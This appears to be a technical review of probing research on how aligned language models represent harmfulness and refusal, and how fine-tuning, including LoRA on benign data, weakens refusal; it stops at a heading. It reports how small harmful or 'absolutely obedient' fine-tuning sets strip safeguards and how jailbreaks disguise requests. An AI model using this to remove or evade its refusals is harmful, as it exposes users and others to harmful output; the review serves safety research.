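# Safety-relevant features in aligned language models and how fine-tuning shifts them, as measured with linear probes

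## Aligned models, fine-tuning and linear probes

Developers make an aligned language model by training it first on large amounts of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, may lead it to answer requests that it used to refuse. The model may no longer distinguish those requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway.

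A fine-tuned model that produces harmful text may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but fail to refuse. Its answers can't show which, because they would look the same in both cases. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) distinguishes recognising harm from carrying out a refusal. Researchers can examine recognition separately with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally. If the probe can sort harmful requests from harmless ones, those numbers still contain the distinction. In that case, the model may need only a repaired link between the distinction and the refusal, whereas a model that has lost the distinction would have to learn it again.

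### Layers, attention outputs and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). The attention part moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, every head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, combines information from their vectors using those weights, and produces a new vector. The attention output is the sum of the heads' vectors. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function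 and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that a whole layer fits on one line, as in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The MLP works on the vector after the attention output has been added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum h the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine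 the next token.

The word "activation" covers all of these vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it interchangeably with "representation", and papers on safety often say "features" for the same thing. Readers may therefore need to check which vector a study means. A probe on a(l) has access only to what one attention layer contributed, while a probe on h(l) has access to everything accumulated up to that point. Fine-tuning could disturb an attention output while the residual stream still carries the same distinction from earlier layers, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

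### How models learn to refuse, and how fine-tuning weakens refusal

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a typical training sequence. The Llama 2 chat models, which are used in much of the research on this subject, began as ordinary pretrained models. Meta first trained them on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that stage, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Meta also trained the chat models specifically for safety.

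Alignment training acts on what the model writes. It rewards refusals of harmful requests but doesn't specify how the model should recognize them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model already has representations of harmful content from pretraining, and that alignment mostly connects them to refusals. If this is right, that connection could break while the representations remain intact.

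Research in 2023 made clear that refusal is easy to break. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmful rate is the share of responses rated 5, so it excludes answers that only partly help with a harmful request.

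| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", none with harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
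| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values for one model differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the conversation), so values can be reliably compared only within a row. The lower rows drew most of the attention because they cover Alpaca and Dolly, everyday instruction datasets that people use with no wish to remove the model's safeguards. The damage was smaller than with harmful data but still considerable, and it generally grew when Qi and colleagues used larger learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend. Later work has confirmed the effect on newer models. Guo and colleagues measured harmful rates of up to 85.7% after only 100 benign examples, in models that had started near zero, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety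 after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples took only five update steps, which led Qi and colleagues to suspect that alignment had changed the model only near the surface. Five steps seem few for erasing the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, but the rate of harmful responses cannot show whether they did. That rate also changes for reasons unrelated to refusal. More passes over Alpaca did not necessarily raise it further, and they thought this was probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

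### LoRA

Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights in their main experiments. Many later studies use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W0 and trains an addition to it:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever runs the training chooses the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d and k. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

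For an input x, the adapted matrix outputs W0x + BAx. The second term lies in the same space of at most r dimensions for every x. A low rank therefore limits the number of independent directions in which the output can move, but not how far it can move along them. The change also affects parts of the model that were not adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLPs, but the MLPs in such a model still receive altered inputs and so produce altered outputs. Activations before and after LoRA should thus differ in nearly every layer, including in parts whose weights never changed.

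### What a linear probe computes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. They trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The comparison is apt partly because training a probe does not change the network.

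With two classes, harmful and harmless, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe learns a weight for each entry of the activation vector h, and a single offset b. The weights form the vector w. Multiplying each entry of h by its weight, summing the products and adding b gives a score, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero giving one half. The points with score zero form a flat boundary in activation space, and w is perpendicular to it. A change in the activation therefore affects the score only if it has a component along w.

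A linear probe's success shows that a flat boundary mostly separates the two classes. Failure shows less, since the information might be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train any probe separately, after the model, and that even an accurate probe does not establish that the model uses the same information to produce its output.

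### A probing experiment, step by step

The experiment begins with a choice of prompts. Four collections recur in this field:

- AdvBench is a set of malicious requests, which *False Sense of Security* (2025), for example, uses to test probes trained on other data.
- Alpaca contains ordinary instructions such as a request for health tips, and it serves both as benign fine-tuning data and as a source of harmless prompts.
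- XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming vocabulary: killing a Python process, killing a person.
- OR-Bench tests for excessive refusal, with prompts that sound harmful but are not, alongside a smaller set of toxic ones.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. His probes start from models that had not yet been aligned, but the procedure is the same for an aligned model. He fed each XSTest prompt to the model, recorded the residual stream after every layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B this produces 4,096 numbers per prompt and layer. Late tokens are the natural choice because a token cannot attend to later ones, so a token near the start of a prompt carries no information about how the prompt ends.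 Other researchers use only the last token or average over all of them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, excluded the system prompt from the probe's input in their deception experiments. The system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the probe could have picked up the label from the text.

Tsatsos then put the 4,096 numbers on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, and fitted the logistic regression. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights and only a few hundred examples can score well by memorising them, so it has to be tested on prompts that weren't used in the fitting. He went further and divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts. He trained on seven groups and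 tested on the eighth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. If a probe had only learned to treat "kill" as a sign of an unsafe prompt, that would not help it on a held-out group where both safe and unsafe prompts contain the word. He also chose the layer using only the training groups, because choosing the layer that does best on the test prompts would inflate the result.

### Accuracy and AUC

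Accuracy, the share of prompts that the probe classifies correctly, is the simplest summary of the test. It requires a threshold, normally a score of zero, above which a prompt counts as harmful. It also depends on the mix of safe and harmful prompts. On XSTest, a classifier that labeled every prompt safe would reach 56%, since 250 of the 450 prompts are safe.

AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 5 and 2, and two harmless prompts scores of 1 and −3. With the threshold at 0, it misclassifies one harmless prompt, so its accuracy is 75%. But both harmful prompts score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC is 1, and moving the threshold to 1.5 would raise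 the accuracy to 100%. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUC because no single threshold is comparable across types of probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data. Accuracy is still useful when a probe runs as an alarm, because an alarm needs a fixed threshold.

### Probing before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not change the number of dimensions in the activation vectors, so a researcher can apply the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model with the same w, b and any rescaling. This frozen probe tests whether the old boundary still divides the new activations. A researcher can also record the fine-tuned model's activations on labelled prompts and fit a new boundary to them. This is a retrained probe, which Tsatsos calls the successor's own probe. If it does well, some flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in the fine-tuned model, though it may differ from the original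 one. The best-known result in this area comes from *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025), which applied a frozen probe after LoRA training and found that accuracy fell by more than ten points at every layer. The type of probe affects how to interpret this result and how to compare it with later studies in which refusal disappears but harmful requests remain separable.

Studies also differ in whether they probe activations on the prompt alone or include those on a response. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations on the prompt cannot depend on the answer that follows, and a probe on them can use only the request. Li and colleagues included responses. Their "safety features" are activations on harmful prompts together with safe responses, and their probe had to distinguish these pairs from benign material. Because refusals use stock wording ("I cannot help with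 that") that differs from ordinary helpful replies, such a probe might separate the classes mainly by detecting refusals rather than the harmfulness of the request. A probe on the prompt alone therefore gives more direct evidence of whether a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request.

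## Where probes find safety information in a single aligned model

Researchers have trained probes on aligned models' single attention heads, whole attention and MLP outputs, and residual stream, and on different tokens of the same prompt. Probes at almost all of these locations could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal that the model is about to refuse is more localized.

### Single attention heads

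In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama-2-chat that matter for safety and for little else. They used probes as a baseline for their own methods. They gave the model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 420 harmless ones from a cleaned version of Alpaca, recorded the output of every attention head, and trained a separate linear classifier on each head's output. They used 600 of the instructions for training and 240 for testing. The 7B model has 1,024 heads and the 13B model has 1,600.

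About half the heads in each model scored above 0.95. The weakest head scored 0.78 in the 7B model and 0.74 in the 13B model, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Heads in the middle layers generally scored higher than those near the beginning or end.

A probe on nearly any single head in the 7B model can separate the two sets of instructions, even though a head computes only 128 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. There are two likely reasons. First, all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so once early layers have added the distinction to it, most later heads will pick up some of it whatever else they do. Second, the two sets differ in much more than harmfulness, so a head that tracks topic or vocabulary would also separate them, and a simple word count might too.

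The probe is a poor tool for locating safety information because it is accurate almost everywhere. With 240 test instructions, one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to two or three instructions, and differences of about that size determine the ranking of some 500 heads that all score above 0.95. The ranking also cannot separate heads that help produce refusals from heads that carry the same information for another purpose. A model needs to register that a request is about fraud whether it answers or declines. For the same loss of general ability, Wei and colleagues damaged safety less by removing the highest-scoring heads than by removing individual weights selected by their own method.

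### Fifty-five categories of harm

A probe trained on AdvBench lumps many kinds of harm together. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, instead trained one probe for each of 55 categories, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each probe had to separate ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts. They probed the attention output and the residual stream in turn:

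| Probed vector | Mean accuracy, test data | Mean accuracy, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The unfamiliar data were 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. Shah and colleagues scored each of these prompts by the highest probability from any of the 55 probes, so a single probe was enough to label a prompt harmful.

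They preferred the attention output, but the one-point gap on the test data is weak evidence for that choice, because the test data amounts to only two prompts, a tenth of the twenty. The probes used activations from every token, which gives more data points, but tokens from the same prompt are far from independent.

The drop from 0.90 to 0.65 is more informative because the model had not changed. New prompts alone lowered the probes' scores by 25 points, more than twice the ten-point fall that made the LoRA study by Li and colleagues well known. The attention-output probes did fairly well on HarmBench in the middle layers, but in the first and last layers they tended to call harmful requests safe, even though one alarm out of 55 was enough to flag a request. They missed far more harmful requests in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each category had only ten harmful examples, so a probe could easily learn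 something peculiar to those ten, which may explain the errors. At layer 16, the weapons probe ranked "Talal", "the" and "Halifax" above "terrorism", and the data-theft probe at layer 19 had a very similar list of top-scoring words.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the 55 categories occupy different directions. They put the weight vectors of the 55 probes into one matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. They then counted how many directions were needed to reach 95% of the total, which is called the effective rank. It was one in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 vectors were close to parallel in those layers.

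This doesn't establish that harmfulness is a single direction. All the probes used Alpaca as their harmless class, so every weight vector had to point away from ordinary instructions, which alone would give them a large shared component. Accuracy also stayed high when the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, so the first direction was one of several that separated the classes. This matters when following a single probe through fine-tuning, because the direction it relies on can change while others still separate the same prompts.

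### What attention and MLP layers contribute

Wei and colleagues suggested that later probing work should look more closely at the MLPs. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared attention and MLP modules in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model that its developer made from it by alignment training. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which matches each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one of similar structure, so a probe can learn much less from style and length than it can with AdvBench and Alpaca. For every layer, the researchers trained probes on 70 prompt pairs and tested them on the other 30.

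They first probed each module's output separately, a(l) for attention and m(l) for the MLP. Averaged over layers, the attention probes had the higher AUC in all 36 models. The gap was widest in the early layers and narrowed with depth. The MLP probes also separated the prompts better than chance.

A module's output can carry information that the residual stream already holds, and the next measurement tested for that. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream before and after each addition and took the difference:

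attention gain = AUC[h(l − 1) + a(l)] − AUC[h(l − 1)]

MLP gain = AUC[h(l)] − AUC[h(l − 1) + a(l)]

Attention had positive gains, mostly in early layers, while the MLP gains were close to zero or slightly negative. An MLP takes the residual stream as its input, so it probably repeats a distinction that attention has already put there. Probing m(l) alone would have made the MLPs appear to contribute to recognising harm, although they add almost nothing to what a probe can read from the stream.

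To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues used the model's own vocabulary. The final matrix, which scores every token, normally acts on the last layer's residual stream, but a researcher can also apply it, after the model's final normalisation step, to the stream at an earlier point and see which words that vector already favours. They chose eight tokens that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight that tend to open a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". With z for a token's score, the refusal evidence in a vector h is:

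RES(h) = log Σ exp(z), over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(z), over compliance tokens

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of a refusal token's probability to a compliance token's. An increase of 2.3 makes the ratio about ten times larger. The amount of refusal that a module "writes" is the change in RES when the module adds its output. Subtracting the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones leaves the part that depends on harmfulness, so a module that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal scores zero.

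By this measure the MLPs write most of the refusal. Their total over all layers exceeded that of attention in every instruct model. Comparing base and instruct models then gives an idea of what alignment training does. The AUC for harmfulness did not systematically rise in either kind of module, and in the MLPs it fell somewhat. Refusal writing by the MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, and by attention in 12. Other features of the writing changed as well:

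| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Negative writing as a ratio of positive, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing as a ratio of positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Positive writing relative to control vocabularies, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Positive writing relative to control vocabularies, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.0% | 63.9% |

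The first two rows show how much layers offset each other. In the instruct models, attention layers still removed more harm-dependent refusal evidence than they added. The control vocabularies in the next two rows are 16 sets of other tokens, equal in size to the refusal and compliance sets. A ratio near one, as for the MLPs in base models, means a module favours refusal words no more than arbitrary ones.

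The result in the last row is the least certain. The researchers gave the instruct models their usual chat format and measured just before the answer, but measured base models at the last token of the input. In a check on six pairs, five of them from the original 18, they gave the base and instruct models the same plain text and measured at the same token. MLP writing was still stronger in all six instruct models, but its concentration in late layers increased in only two. The method also favours late layers, because the final matrix is fitted to the last layer's output and an early layer may prepare a refusal in a form that only later layers turn into words. The choice of words seems to matter less. With four token lists in each of three instruct models, MLP writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 cases.

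If the comparison is right, pretraining already produces the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and alignment training mostly strengthens the response to it. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment connects existing representations to refusals.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Software wraps a user's request to an instruct model in a chat template, a fixed series of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the 7B Llama 2 chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, comparing the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template that follows it. The model can draw on the whole request at either position.

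Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 refused less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. On harmful AdvBench instructions, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3. The models seemed to form part of their refusal only while processing the template.

For most prompts, harmfulness and refusal go together, because aligned models refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. A classifier that separates these two groups could be reading either property. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes, namely harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each position and layer they computed the mean activation of refused harmful instructions, μ1, and of accepted harmless ones, μ2. They then scored the activation h of each misjudged instruction:

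s(h) = cos(h, μ1) − cos(h, μ2)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length one. A positive score means the instruction is nearer to the refused harmful group. The score requires no training beyond computing the two means, but it is closely related to a linear probe because s(h) is positive exactly when h lies on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

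At the last token of the instruction, activations were on average grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and activations were grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Some individual instructions deviated from these averages.

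Each position also yields a direction, from the mean of one group to the mean of the other. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction, taken at the instruction, and the refusal direction, taken at the template, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless instructions could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Because both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals cannot show that they represent different things.

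The reply-inversion test avoids this problem. The researchers appended a question to each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to use an agreeable word to report that a request is harmful. For harmless instructions, which should get a "No" without intervention, the answers began to switch to "Certainly" when the researchers added the harmfulness direction, but generally stayed at "No" when they added the refusal direction. For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

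The result for the harmfulness direction is hard to explain as an effect of refusal, because pushing the model towards refusing should not make it answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous, because "No" is a different reply from "I cannot help with that" and the direction might simply favour negative words in general. Even so, the two directions had opposite effects on the same question. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results with other wordings and in the other models. They also found that the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed after harmful fine-tuning.

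They also found that the harmfulness direction varied with the type of risk, while refusal directions were similar across risk types. This seems to conflict with the nearly parallel probes that Shah and colleagues found, but those probes pooled all the tokens of a prompt, which could hide a distinction between risks that is clear at one token.

The position of a probe therefore affects what its accuracy means. A probe at the last template token, trained on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, may be detecting the coming refusal. Weng and colleagues measured their instruct models at that point, so their AUC values for these models could reflect both harmfulness and the coming refusal. The results for their base models are less ambiguous because those models were not trained to refuse. The same study supports the idea that refusal forms just before the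 answer. In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning first, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing stayed low until the token before the visible answer, where the median total jumped to 16.76.

### What safety training adds

Another way to find safety information is to record the same activations before and after safety training and examine the difference. Pan, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refused plain harmful requests. They trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised or reworded to get past refusal, and included harmless OR-Bench prompts so it would not learn to refuse everything. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which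 uses pairs of a better and a worse response. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of responses to jailbreaks dropped from 0.65 to 0.05.

For each layer, the researchers took the activation x at the first generated token before training and looked for the matrix W and offset b that best predict the activation after training:

x(after) ≈ Wx + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. The difference W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the input. Pan and colleagues call the space of these changes the safety residual space. "Residual" here means what training added and is unrelated to the residual stream. They applied singular value decomposition to W − I to get perpendicular directions, ordered by singular value. The decomposition doesn't include shifts that are identical for all inputs, because those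 go into b.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was one throughout the first ten layers, rose to a peak around layer 20, and returned to one at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The largest direction, used as a linear classifier, predicted whether the model would refuse with high accuracy in later layers, but an ordinary probe direction did better in early layers.

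Several of the smaller directions also predicted refusal. In each layer, the researchers picked the most accurate of the first 100 directions. It was nearly as accurate as the ordinary probe, although the two directions were almost perpendicular. Picking the best of 100 would inflate any result, but components taken from the trained model's activations, rather than from the change, failed to predict refusal even when selected the same way. Pan and colleagues concluded that an ordinary probe direction is a blend of several safety features.

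They then identified the prompt words that contributed most to individual directions. For one jailbreak that posed as a fictional study, the largest direction at layer 14 responded to "divisive" and "ideologies", the actual subject of the request. The second responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the sixth to "happy" and "help", which came from an instruction to begin the answer agreeably. The smaller directions seem to represent the disguise more than the harm, as expected from training on disguised requests.

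The method can only find what training changed. Pan and colleagues point out that a feature the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content, needs no update and may be absent from the safety residual space. Their starting model was also already aligned, so the several directions reflect further safety training and may not show how the model first learned to refuse.

### Readable information and used information

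An accurate probe shows that information is present and linearly readable, but not that any later layer uses it. For example, probes separate harmful from harmless requests about as well in base models as in instruct models, yet base models rarely refuse harmful requests. The harmful instructions that models accepted in Zhao and colleagues' study are a similar case within aligned models, since their activations grouped with those of other harmful requests.

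Researchers have to change a model's activations and watch its behaviour to find out what it uses. Weng and colleagues ran each harmful request and its benign partner through a model, then copied the attention outputs of a few selected layers from the harmful run into the benign one. Refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100 benign requests in Gemma 4 12B, and from 11 to 39 in Qwen3 8B. When they also reset the MLP outputs of selected later layers to their values from the benign run, refusals fell to 16 in Gemma and 14 in Qwen3. This suggests that the attention outputs in these two models carried something that led to refusal, mostly through later MLPs.

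The same procedure left refusals at 29 in Qwen3.5 9B, although harmfulness is also readable in that model. The procedure also did not single out particular MLPs. In Gemma 4 12B, resetting the chosen layers removed 82% of the shift towards refusal on benign requests, measured by the same token scores, but resetting randomly chosen later MLPs removed 74%.

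## The study that compared probe accuracy before and after LoRA

Li and colleagues presented their LoRA study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They wanted to know why a model that refuses harmful requests starts answering some of them after LoRA training on harmless data. They used their probing results to design SaLoRA (safety-alignment preserved low-rank adaptation), a version of LoRA that should leave refusals intact.

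### The probing experiment

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for each layer of the original Llama-2-chat-7B, using averaged activations to separate harmful prompts with safe responses from benign prompts with their responses. Their formula has no offset b, so the boundary would have to pass through the origin, though they may have left the offset out of the notation. They then used the original probes to classify activations from copies of the model that they had fine-tuned with LoRA at several ranks.

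Accuracy fell by "more than 10%" at every layer. The original model's accuracies lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.0, so it makes little difference whether the 10% means percentage points or a share of the starting value. Li and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tested, where the benign ones came from, or which dataset they used for fine-tuning in this experiment. The dataset was probably Alpaca, which they used in their main safety tests.

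It is also unclear which activations Li and colleagues probed. In one sentence the probes used MLP outputs "from the last tokens", averaged over all timesteps, and in the next they used the attention head output of each layer. Both descriptions appear in the January 2025 preprint and the conference version. Under either description, Li and colleagues did not probe the residual stream, which may still have separated the two kinds of pair.

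Using the last token is also a different measurement from averaging over all tokens. If the average covers both the request and the response, a 20-token request contributes only a sixth of the tokens when the refusal is 100 tokens long.

### Harmful rates and the explanation for them

Li and colleagues trained four models for one pass over Alpaca and then tested them on 30% of the AdvBench prompts. Llama-Guard-3-8B classified the responses as safe or unsafe. Llama-2-chat-7B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 23.7% after LoRA training at rank 16 and to 31.7% at rank 32. In the other three models, the rate was lower at rank 32 than at rank 16, so a higher rank did not generally do more damage.

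Li and colleagues explained both results by arguing that LoRA had changed the features that cause refusals, so the model's safety mechanism "cannot be activated". The frozen probes support the first claim only in a limited sense, by showing that activations had moved relative to the old boundaries. The second claim also requires refusal to depend on the same features. Li and colleagues relied on earlier research for this and didn't test it, for example by restoring the original activations in a fine-tuned model to see whether refusals came back.

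The harmful rates fit this explanation poorly. Probe accuracy had fallen at every layer, yet 68% of responses to harmful prompts were still safe at rank 32, and 76% at rank 16. Some of these responses may have been evasive or useless rather than refusals, but so many safe responses would be unlikely if the refusal mechanism could no longer be activated. It is more plausible that the features shifted far enough to prevent refusal on some prompts but not others. In that case, the frozen probes should misclassify mainly the harmful prompts that the fine-tuned model answers. Li and colleagues reported no scores for individual prompts, so this remains untested.

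Their comparison with other defences gives another reason for doubt. One defence, Self-Reminder, adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be a responsible assistant and leaves the weights unchanged. In the LoRA-trained Llama-2-chat-7B, it reduced the harmful rate from 23.7% to 11.7% at rank 16 and from 31.7% to 9.4% at rank 32. The sentence was the same for every request, so it did not indicate which ones were harmful. The model could therefore still recognize many of the harmful requests it had been answering, unless the reminder made it refuse nearly everything, which Li and colleagues did not check. The reminder had much less effect on the other two model families. At rank 32, the rate for Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B fell from 8.7% to 7.8%, and the rate for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 stayed at about 72%.

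### Proposition 1

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why training on benign text should disturb safety. It concerns a single weight matrix W and its adapter ΔW, which in LoRA is the product BA. The argument uses these terms:

- X contains the inputs to W on benign training text, with one column per token.
- Y = (W + ΔW)X contains the outputs.
- G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to Y. It gives the rate at which the loss would change if each output number increased.
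- W_S is the part of W that responds most strongly to harmful prompts. They write it as Σ αᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, a sum over perpendicular directions vᵢ, each with a strength αᵢ.
- γ is a positive number smaller than ‖W_S X‖. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
- σ_min(G) is the smallest singular value of G, the least amount by which G stretches any vector of length one.

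With grad(ΔW) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter, the proposition is:

‖W_S grad(ΔW)ᵀ‖ > γ σ_min(G)

The chain rule gives grad(ΔW) = GXᵀ, so the matrix on the left equals W_S X Gᵀ. The norm of W_S X is larger than γ, and multiplying by Gᵀ leaves at least σ_min(G) times that norm. So if benign text activates the safety part of the weights, the gradient on benign text overlaps with that part. This assumption is mild, because W_S X is zero only if every benign input is exactly perpendicular to every safety direction.

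The bound is uninformative when σ_min(G) is zero, because a norm can't be negative, and ordinary training makes σ_min(G) zero. A language model learns by predicting each next token. The last token of a training example has no successor, so the loss doesn't include a prediction from it, and no other token can attend to it. Changing its output therefore wouldn't change the loss, so its column in G is all zeros and G's smallest singular value is zero. Padding tokens, which bring the examples in a batch to equal length, have the same effect.

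One could leave these tokens out and apply the proposition to the rest. The bound is then positive if no token's gradient is a linear combination of the others', which is impossible when there are more tokens than output dimensions. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs and the batch size of 16 that Li and colleagues used, the batch exceeds this limit once examples average more than 256 tokens.

Using a different convention for singular values does not fix the bound. Many textbooks count only as many singular values as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer, and the smallest can then be positive even with surplus tokens. But the inequality may then be false. With one output dimension and two tokens, W_S X = (1, −1) and G = (1, 1) give a counterexample. The only singular value of G under this convention is √2, so the left side should be positive, but it is 1 − 1 = 0.

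Even a positive bound would not imply a loss of refusal, because a norm has no sign. An update that overlaps with the safety weights might strengthen their response to harmful prompts as easily as weaken it. The bound also doesn't compare the update's size with that of the original weights. It concerns the full gradient for ΔW, whereas LoRA trains B and A. Since B starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent keeps only the part of the gradient in the r input directions of A, which are random at initialization. The rank r does not appear in the proposition, so it cannot explain why one rank does more damage than another.

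*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama instruct model rose from 82% to 95% after ordinary LoRA training on benign data. The proposition applies equally to that model and to Llama-2-chat-7B.

### The safety module

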